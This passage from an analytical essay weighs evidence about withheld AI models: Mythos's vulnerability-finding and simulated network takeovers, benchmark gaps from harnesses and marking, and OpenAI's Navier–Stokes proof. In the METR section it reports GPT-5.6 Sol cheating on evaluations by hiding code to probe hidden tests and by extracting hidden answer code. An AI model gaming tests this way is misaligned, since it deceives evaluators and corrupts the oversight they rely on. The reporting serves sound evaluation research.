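This is the strongest result for AISLE's position, because the scanner found new flaws without a person pointing to them. It is weaker as a reproduction of Anthropic's search. Fort does not report where the known FreeBSD flaw would have ranked among the hundreds of findings, and his team would have missed it if it had ranked below the top 40. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* notes that he also does not claim the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw. He compares his costs with a price "in the tens of thousands of dollars" for Anthropic's FreeBSD finding, but Carlini and colleagues give the $20,000 figure for OpenBSD.

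In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar later ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models, and at first both appeared to miss the flaw. One of them, GPT-OSS-20b, had also missed it in one of Fort's three runs, so a single failure by that model is unsurprising. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a scaffold in which one model directs several specialised ones and keeps a record of what they have tried. Its developer reports reproducing Anthropic's findings and discovering new flaws with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight model GLM 5.1.

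The table sets the main tests side by side. Their standards for a correct answer differ, so it gives only a rough comparison.

| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | The function, with hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| Semgrep | The function, no hints | 0 of 40 runs complete, many partly right | 3 of 40 runs complete, many partly right |
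| Semgrep | The whole file | 0 of 40 runs complete | 0 of 40 runs complete |
| David and Gervais | The whole file, with reading tools | 4 of 9 runs | 0 of 9 runs |
| Vidoc Security | The whole file, divided into parts | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs |
| Fort, scanner | The whole file, with briefing and review | 13 of 18 runs | Not reported |

(The three complete answers on the OpenBSD function leave out a DeepSeek run that described the flaw and then concluded that the code was safe.)

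A scaffold made the clearest difference for Opus 4.6, which missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but found it in all three of Vidoc's. Dividing the file probably explains most of this difference, since Opus 4.6 also did much better in Semgrep's test when it saw only the function. GPT-5.4 does not fit this pattern. When Semgrep showed it the OpenBSD function, it gave two of the three components in six of eight runs, yet it failed in all three of Vidoc's runs.

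### Does Mythos find more flaws?

None of these tests compares Mythos with a public model in the same scaffold. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the other public evidence and concludes that it is unclear how much better Mythos is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

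Results varied between projects. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April and attributed 271 of them to Mythos. In curl, a data-transfer program that many AI tools had already examined, Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but only one was real, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, claims that AISLE's system matches Mythos at finding flaws, and notes that public FreeBSD advisories credit AISLE and Anthropic with three flaws each. Such counts depend on where each company looked and how much it spent, and Anthropic had many findings that were not yet public.

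Epoch AI thinks Mythos's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws matter. The evidence for this comes mostly from companies with access. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reports that Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws and considered the false positive rate better than human testers'. But Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that companies consistently got the best results when experienced researchers checked the findings. Being able to write exploits also helps, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

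### Mythos and earlier models on a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to Mythos, so it could compare the model directly with public ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates the whole attack would take a person 20 hours. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

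Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and no earlier model had completed it. On average it finished 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, finished 16. The three complete attacks alone are weak evidence that Mythos is better than Opus 4.6. If the two models were equally likely to succeed and their 20 runs produced three successes, all three would come from Mythos about one time in ten. The average number of steps uses information from every run and shows a moderate lead.

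ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs. The earlier version had failed on Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. Epoch AI explains that the earlier version was internal and that Project Glasswing's members received the newer one. Some people had concluded that Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5 because they were looking at the earlier version's results.

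AISI's test and AISLE's measure different abilities. AISLE's models each had to answer a question about one function, while AISI's had to keep an attack going through dozens of steps. On shorter, isolated tasks, Mythos has almost no lead. According to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*, Mythos completed more than 85% of AISI's "Apprentice" tasks, and GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did about as well. The two sets of results are compatible because a small model can recognise a flaw that Mythos found and still be unable to carry out an attack.

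AISI's networks were also easier to attack than most real ones. Nobody was defending them, and models faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. The simulation didn't require models to find unknown flaws in a large program, so it doesn't show whether Mythos is better at searching for them.

### What the reproductions imply for restricted access

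Anthropic said it aimed to let defenders repair important software before models with similar abilities became widely available. How much this helps defenders depends on what attackers can already do with public models.

On one reading, the reproductions show that the restriction protects very little. An attacker can already look for flaws with GPT-5.4 or an open-weight model, and can do so cheaply with Fort's scanner. False alarms are also less of a problem for an attacker, who needs only one real flaw, than for a defender who wants to find every flaw. Organisations outside the programme go without the best tool, and Fort worries that stressing one restricted model could discourage them from using the tools they have. Vidoc Security argues that defenders should prepare for a world in which these abilities are already public. The restriction may also have had a different purpose. The Decoder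 cites a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic was holding Mythos back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers.

On the other reading, the reproductions do not affect the main reason for the restriction. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that Mythos's ability to develop exploits was one of Anthropic's primary motivations, and that they were most concerned by its ability to combine exploits into complete attacks. Neither AISLE nor Vidoc tried to build a working exploit. The April article already included the comparison of 181 exploits with two and the advice to use public models for finding flaws, so the emphasis on exploits does not seem to be a response to the reproductions, even though Cheng and colleagues published after them, on 22 May.

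The second reading fits the evidence better, though it supports a narrower claim than many people took from the announcement. The restriction can keep attackers from using a model that turns flaws into working attacks much more often and with less human help, but public models already give them some ability to find serious flaws. Carlini and colleagues mention that an outside company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw with human guidance, so the restriction hinders a skilled attacker less than an unskilled one.

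The benefit also lasts only as long as Mythos's lead. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and estimated that Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The lead was shorter on The Last Ones. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that by May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had also taken over the whole network in its best attempt.

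## The same model name with different scores: Reflection 70B, o3 and GPT-6 Astra

AISI could compare Mythos with public models because it ran all of them on the same simulated network. Most outsiders have only their own score for one model and a laboratory's published score for another. Part of the gap between two such scores comes from differences in harness, settings and marking. Cases where both sides tested a model with the same name indicate how large that part can be.

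### Where outsiders got the published scores

Anyone can download gpt-oss-20b, a small language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, so an outsider can be sure of testing the right model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that it scored 60.7% at high reasoning effort and 53.2% at medium on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that require a model to repair faults in real software. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. As of March 2026, Mavrin knew of no independent reproduction of these scores (*In harmony with gpt-oss*, 2026). OpenAI had not disclosed its harness or the tools the model could use.

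Mavrin worked out the tools from the model's behaviour. In the public logs of another test, the larger gpt-oss-120b had called a file-editing tool 860 times, although the harness had no such tool. He took this as a habit from training. He then gave the model 651 pieces of reasoning from earlier runs, with no tools defined, and recorded which tools it tried to use. When he asked it to list its tools, it named more than 170, most of them invented. He kept the few that it also called, which list folders, search text, open files, edit them and run commands.

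He also wrote a harness that used Harmony, the message format OpenAI had trained the model on, whereas other software converts Harmony into a more common format. The model did not call the tools reliably when Mavrin put their definitions where OpenAI's guide recommends, but it did when he moved them to the system message, the part of the prompt that sets up the model.

With these pieces in place, Mavrin got 60.4% on the coding test at high effort and 53.3% at medium. His 95% confidence interval for the high-effort score runs from 56.2 to 64.8%, so the test could not have detected a difference of two or three points. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, he got 91.7% with tools, against OpenAI's 90.4%.

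The agreement is good evidence that OpenAI's scores were honest, with two reservations. Mavrin knew the numbers he was trying to reach and does not say how many versions of the harness he tried. At high effort, he kept restarting runs that exceeded the model's text limit until they finished, which gave some tasks extra attempts. He mentions no such restarts at medium effort, where the scores agree just as closely.

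The same paper shows how wrong an outsider could have been without this work. OpenAI reported 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b on SWE-bench Verified, but the model scored 26% on the public leaderboard, which uses one open harness. Devstral Small 2, from the French company Mistral, scored 68% in Mistral's harness and 56.4% on the leaderboard. Mavrin blames the harness for gpt-oss-120b's 36-point gap. The 860 calls to a missing tool make that plausible, but he reproduced only the smaller model's scores.

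Epoch AI compared reported scores with its own measurements for one leading model from each of eight developers, using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It divided each gap by the standard error of its own measurement, which was between 2 and 3.2 points, and would have counted a result above 1.96 as significant. No gap came close to that threshold. The largest was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta reported at 69.8% and Epoch AI measured at 67%.

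With those standard errors, a test of this kind can detect only overstatements of at least about 4 to 6 points. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves (Mistral's came from another evaluator), six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference was 1.1 points. This is weak evidence that companies choose their better runs, since six or more of the seven would be higher one time in sixteen even if overstatement and understatement were equally likely.

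GPQA's format probably helps explain the close agreement. A model reads a question and picks an answer, which leaves little for a harness to do. At medium effort, according to OpenAI's model card, tools raised gpt-oss-20b's score from 66% to 67.1% on GPQA and from 72.1% to 90.4% on AIME 2025. Epoch AI warns that its finding may not extend to other benchmarks. The most likely exception is a test in which a model acts over many steps.

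### Reflection 70B and the doubt about which model was running

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B and called it the world's top open-source model. He said he had built it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to notice and correct its own mistakes. He reported scores of 89.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 99.2% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems. He also released the weights, so outsiders could test the claim at once.

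Outsiders could not reproduce Reflection 70B's reported scores. OODA Loop records that two days later Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, reported an MMLU score equal to that of the older Llama 3 70B and well below that of Llama 3.1 70B. Apparently, either the extra training had made the model worse or the file contained something other than the announced model. Shumer replied that the upload had gone wrong and mixed the weights of several models, according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024).

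Shumer then gave selected testers access to a version running on a private server. In a statement that Enigrand reposted in *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"*, Artificial Analysis said this version performed impressively, though still below the original claims. But the testers could see only its answers, so they couldn't confirm what produced them. New public weights released later again did significantly worse than the private version. Meanwhile, users found signs that the server sometimes passed their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

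Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data and run the server, published a post-mortem about a month after the launch. VentureBeat (2024) reports that he blamed a bug in the code that handled model responses during marking. His corrected scores fell from 79.7% to 70.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 99.2% to 95.2% on GSM8K. Two other scores fell by two to three points, while MMLU and GPQA rose slightly. He denied that the server had used Claude, although he could reproduce some of the odd answers that had made users suspicious.

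Chaudhary also released weights, training data and marking code, which let anyone test the model he described in October. These files could not prove that it was the model behind the September scores. One sceptic on Reddit pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model to imitate the suspicious behaviour. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights on launch day, as Anthropic did for some of its secret flaw reports, would have answered this objection. It would not have established which model was running on the private server, because the operator could have run any model there.

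The Reflection case was primarily a failure of attribution. Even if the new figures are all correct, they don't support the original claim, because no outsider can connect them to the model that Shumer announced.

### Two models called o3

The released version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, scored far lower on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark than the version OpenAI had announced, though nobody suspects deception. In each puzzle, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The non-profit ARC Prize runs the benchmark and tests leading models on 100 unpublished puzzles.

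ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 in December 2024. According to its report, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the preview scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize estimates the cost at about $27 per puzzle for the lower score and $4,560 for the higher one.

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort, the model gave no answer to seven puzzles. These counted as wrong, but getting all seven right would have raised the score only to 60%. With 100 puzzles, chance alone would very rarely produce a drop from 75.7% to 53%.

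OpenAI confirmed five differences between the two versions:

- The public model was a different model.
- It could read images, whereas the preview handled only text.
- It had less computing available for each answer.
- OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but had not trained the released model directly on the benchmark.
- OpenAI had adjusted the released model for chat and other products.

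Nobody can say how much each change contributed to the 23-point drop, because they all happened together. ARC Prize wrote in December that it had not tested a version without the puzzle training, so the effect of that training was unknown even before the other changes.

The released model might have scored higher at high effort, but it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles before failing or timing out. It got 82% of those right, or about 30, so its score on all 100 could be anywhere from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard because the puzzles the model answered first tended to be easier.

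Someone who tried in April to reproduce the December result with "o3" would have failed badly. The failure would have shown that customers were not getting the announced performance, which matters more to most buyers than whether the December score was accurate. It would not have cast doubt on that score, which ARC Prize had measured itself.

Llama 4 raised the same problem in 2025. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recalls that critics accused Meta of publishing results from an internal version instead of the released one, and that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged them. Epoch AI found no significant gap for Llama 4 Maverick on GPQA, but that is only one benchmark.

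### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark from ARC Prize, puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many levels the model completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, both on unpublished games.

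The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it has written. The Provider Adapter uses two features that OpenAI designed for its own models. One preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that testers cannot read. The other, compaction, replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

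OpenAI had explained why these features matter a few weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, after every action. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. With both features on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

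The features contain no information about the games. They work a little like letting a person remember a game instead of making them reread their notes before every move. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted this kind of help, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report them and the cost.

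ARC Prize tested Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort levels. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 points, slightly smaller than the gap between the headline figures. The 99.9% is also the highest of six close results. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the order of the six may be due to chance.

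More reasoning effort usually raises the score a great deal in the Standard harness. It makes almost no difference in the Provider Adapter, because the test is so easy there that every result is already near the maximum. An outsider who saw only the adapter's results might wrongly conclude that reasoning effort doesn't matter for these games.

OpenAI gave the 99.9% figure on its launch page and declared the benchmark saturated. That is accurate for Astra with features any developer can use. But people mistakenly compared this figure with Sol's 7.8%, which ARC Prize had measured in its standard set-up. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did so. That comparison gives a gain of 92 points, while the scores in the standard set-up, 7.8% for Sol and 62.7% for Astra, give a gain of 55. With OpenAI's features on for both models, the gain is about 60 points, although Sol's 38.3% came from the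 public games and Astra's score from the unpublished ones. Astra's lead over Sol is very large in either set-up, and about a third of the 92 points came from mixing the two.

Using the same harness doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between companies' models, though. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older OpenAI interface without features that Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the test put Sol at a disadvantage against Claude Opus 5, which held the record at the time.

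A more elaborate harness can raise the score further. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 30.2% for that model. NVIDIA put Opus 5 inside AVO, an agent with permanent memory and a supervising process that steps in when progress stalls, and reported 100% on the 25 public games. NVIDIA sells AI hardware and has an interest in such results, but it warns that the two scores are not a controlled comparison, because the games, the reasoning effort and almost everything around the model differed. The whole system produced the gain, as with Huang and Yang's checking procedure for olympiad proofs.

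Other figures in OpenAI's launch post also changed after publication. According to TNW, Fortune compared archived copies of the post and found five altered metrics. Sol's score on ExploitBench, a security test, rose from 5.5% to 11.5% because the new figure came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. An outsider trying to match the higher figure with the public version of Sol would have been running the same model at a different reasoning level. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the version of the model, the scaffold and the run.

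### Three ways to mark the same runs of GPT-5.6 Sol

Scores can differ even when the model, harness and runs are identical. METR (2026), formerly ARC Evals, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated.

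METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test or by using methods the task forbids. In some runs, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to grade its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

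| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's result. Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times, succeeding honestly in three runs, cheating in five and failing in two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, which is the usual rule, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the tester discards the five runs. The model's time horizon would appear to be under 16 hours with the usual rule and longer with either of the others.

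Each rule also has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without the shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its longest and most informative tasks.

The choice changes the ranking too. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of its figures robust. It relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. (METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report. METR says that this review did not alter its conclusions.)

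METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats. Two testers could therefore use the same marking rule and still get different horizons for Sol. A tester who accepts whatever passes the automatic tests, without reading the logs, unknowingly counts cheating as success.

### How large a gap has to be

The table puts these differences in order of size. In every row, both scores carry the same model name.

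| What differed | Model and test | Scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester | Llama 4 Maverick on GPQA Diamond | 69.8% and 67% | 2.8 points |
| The marking code, by Chaudhary's account | Reflection 70B on MATH | 79.7% and 70.8% | 8.9 points |
| The harness | Devstral Small 2 on SWE-bench Verified | 68% and 56.4% | 11.6 points |
| The model version, its training and its computing | o3 on ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% and 53% | 22.7 points |
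| The reasoning effort | gpt-oss-20b on SWE-bench Verified, high and low | 60.7% and 37.4% | 23.3 points |
| The harness | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, maximum effort | 98.6% and 62.7% | 35.9 points |
| The harness, by Mavrin's account | gpt-oss-120b on SWE-bench Verified | 62.4% and 26% | 36.4 points |
| The rule on cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's tasks | Over 270 and 11.3 hours | More than 23-fold |

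When two testers work under different or unknown conditions, a score gap smaller than these effects is weak evidence that the models differ. Suppose a laboratory reports 68% on SWE-bench Verified for a withheld model, and an outsider gets 57% from a public model in a home-made harness. Two tests of Devstral Small 2 differed by at least as much, so these scores cannot establish that the withheld model is better, though it may be.

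How large a gap between scores must be to matter depends on the kind of test. On multiple-choice questions, a gap of 10 points is probably real, since independent testers agreed to within 3 points for all eight models in Epoch AI's comparison. On tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps, even a 30-point gap may come from the harness. If the test conditions are identical, a much smaller gap can be meaningful, provided there are enough tasks to rule out chance.

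An outsider can check a harness before making such a comparison. Laboratories often publish a score for an older, public model next to the new model's score. If the outsider's harness gives the public model the published score, as Mavrin's did for gpt-oss-20b, it probably isn't lowering that model's score. If the result is 20 points too low, there is a problem with the harness or the settings, and the outsider should fix it before saying anything about the withheld model.

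Most of these problems lower an outsider's score, because it is usually the outsider who lacks the right tools, the preserved reasoning or the larger computing budget. If an outsider using a public model falls short of a laboratory's score, that is therefore weak evidence that the withheld model is better. Matching the score despite these handicaps is much stronger evidence that the withheld model has no lead on that test, as long as the outsider has ruled out cheating and contamination.

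## Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts: proofs from a model nobody outside can run

An outsider can check a proof without the model that wrote it, whereas checking a benchmark score requires both the model and the harness. In September and October 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and then 722 manuscripts on other mathematical problems, and credited them all to unreleased internal models. A computer has checked every step of many of the proofs. But a proof doesn't show how many attempts the model needed, so outsiders must rely on OpenAI's account of how its models found the proofs.

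### What a Lean check leaves to human readers

As the unit distance proofs showed, Lean checks only the steps of a proof, so people still have to read the formal statement, the definitions it uses and any unproved assumptions.

The Navier–Stokes problem is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Its official description has four versions. Versions A and B state that a flow that starts smooth stays smooth forever if no outside force acts on it. Version A concerns unlimited space, and version B concerns space that repeats periodically. Versions C and D state that some smooth starting flow breaks down under some smooth outside force.

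If any force is allowed, such a breakdown is easy to construct. A fixed swirl whose speed is multiplied by 1/(1 − t) becomes infinitely fast at time t = 1. This flow solves the equations if the force is defined as whatever makes the two sides equal, but the force then becomes infinite at t = 1 as well. Versions C and D are hard because the force has to stay smooth at that moment too. If a formal statement required a smooth force only before t = 1 and also omitted the limit on the fluid's energy, Lean would accept a proof based on the swirl, and every step of that proof would be correct.

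A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, relies on Lean even more heavily. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof with Claude and published it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, without a traditional paper. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs, which accepted every step. People still have to examine the assumptions, as Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* points out, so Understanding AI's conclusion that the proof can be wrong only if all these programs have bugs holds only for the steps. By 26 November, Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi's weekly newsletter *AI #196*. The length of a Lean proof is therefore a poor measure of a theorem's difficulty.

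### OpenAI's claim of 8 September

OpenAI first described its Navier–Stokes result to reporters on a call. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that nobody outside the company could check the result at that point. The company soon published a paper of about 165 pages and a Lean version.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the proof establishes versions C and D of the problem. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and shrinks until its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. The energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. For example, if a ball of fluid halves in radius and doubles in speed, its energy falls by half. Several terms in the equations grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining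 force is smooth.

The proof doesn't settle versions A and B of the problem, which involve no outside force. Without one, a fluid might still flow smoothly forever. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that many mathematicians regard the version without a force as the real problem.

OpenAI describes the work as follows:

1. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. They set a new internal model, in training since 28 August, to work on all the open ones and a few other problems.
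2. They gave different versions of each problem to different groups of agents. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
3. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's resistance to flowing). They proved that a breakdown can occur there without any outside force.
4. The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. During the effort they also switched to a further-trained version of the model.
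5. They used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the groups' most useful insights, and put these into new prompts. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started.
6. GPT-6 Astra produced and checked the Lean version in another 17 hours.

The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, roughly 12,000 times as many as ten long runs of Huang and Yang's olympiad procedure could use on one problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million.

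Few outsiders could afford a budget of that size, so the absence of a reproduction is almost no evidence about whether a public model could have found the proof.

The claim also covers work by several models and by staff. Two versions of the internal model took part, along with Codex and GPT-6 Astra, and the staff chose the problem and passed ideas between groups. The manuscript names only "OpenAI" as its author. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an anonymous comment by a Belgian researcher, objects that readers therefore cannot tell which contributions came from staff and which from agents.

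By late November the result was well supported but not yet officially recognized. According to Quanta Magazine, the Lean check gives mathematicians confidence that it is correct. Other researchers were already using the proof, and *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) cites specific sections and appendices. According to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours*, the Clay Institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a further wait of at least two years, and general acceptance. It therefore could not award the prize before September 2028, and OpenAI says it does not intend to claim it.

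### What Buckmaster and Alpöge proved

On 7 September, a day before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, released three related results. According to Willison, they had worked for almost a year with Claude and Codex, using Codex mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, and had made their breakthrough on 15 August. They proved that flows can break down under a smooth force in the Euler equations, the Boussinesq equations (in which differences in density drive the flow), and the equations for a fluid seeping through a porous medium.

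They extended a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had needed rougher forces. In the porous-medium case, the earlier force was smooth in space but could jump from one moment to the next. Tao (2026) outlines the method, and Laín-Sanclemente (2026), in *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades*, gives the details. In simplified form:

1. Start with a smooth flow and add a weak ripple with a very short wavelength near one point.
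2. The existing flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, while the ripple hardly affects the existing flow.
3. Once the ripple is strong enough, it amplifies a still finer ripple, and so on without end.
4. Each stage takes much less time than the one before. If the stages last 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a second and so on, infinitely many fit into one second.
5. The outside force absorbs the errors that the approximations leave at each stage. The hard part is to keep these errors so small that the total force is smooth.

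The speed can stay finite while its steepness grows without limit. Suppose the nth ripple has speed 2^−n and wavelength 8^−n. The speeds add up to at most 1, but the steepness of the nth ripple is about its speed divided by its wavelength, which is 4^n.

Without an outside force, a proof has to handle the errors another way. *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, November 2026) does this for the Euler equations by adjusting the starting flow at every stage. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced a proof of breakdown without a force for Navier–Stokes. Faisal reports that by the next day they had still not released a numerical calculation that the proof depends on.

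| Equations | Outside force | Who | AI systems or support | Released in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porous medium, Boussinesq, Euler | Smooth | Buckmaster and Alpöge, with Coiculescu on the porous medium | Claude and Codex, almost a year | 7 September |
| Euler | None | OpenAI | Nearly 100 agents, about 50 hours | September |
| Navier–Stokes | Smooth | OpenAI | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours | 8 September |
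| Euler | None | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu | Support from Anthropic | November |
| Navier–Stokes | None | Alpöge and Buckmaster | AI help throughout | 20 November, key calculation missing |

A result without a force is stronger than one with a smooth force in the same setting, because a force of zero is smooth. OpenAI's Euler theorem is stronger than the September one by Buckmaster and Alpöge in this respect. If the November proof for Navier–Stokes holds up, it will be stronger than OpenAI's.

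### How their work bears on OpenAI's claim

Buckmaster and Alpöge finished their September work before OpenAI finished its own, used other models and proved different theorems. Their work is therefore not a replication of OpenAI's, and it is not evidence about whether OpenAI's model did what the company reported.

Two experts with mainly public models had come close to the Navier–Stokes result by mid-August, which bears on how hard the result was. According to Quomodocumque's *Finite-time blowup*, Tao thought that their method did not seem far, in principle, from a breakdown for Navier–Stokes. He wrote this before OpenAI published its proof, but he probably knew by then that the company claimed to have one, so he may have been judging partly with hindsight. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already done much of the groundwork in public, so the 88 hours OpenAI's agents took do not represent all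 the work between the textbook problem and the solution.

But nobody had taken the last step, from the Euler equations to Navier–Stokes. The Navier–Stokes equations include viscosity, which tends to smooth a flow out, so a proof for them has to overcome an obstacle that the Euler proofs do not face. Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved that problem in September, and much stronger models were available by November, so the pair's later results cannot show what the public models of August could do.

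It is also uncertain whether their tools were publicly available. Willison doesn't say which versions of Claude they used, and Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes it. In September, Buckmaster described the collaboration as purely personal, but in their November paper Alpöge and colleagues thank Anthropic for supporting "the collaboration from which this paper grew". They don't say when the support began or whether it included unreleased models.

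### Were the two efforts independent?

Both sides agree that OpenAI began after hearing a rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work, but they disagree about what else the company may have learned.

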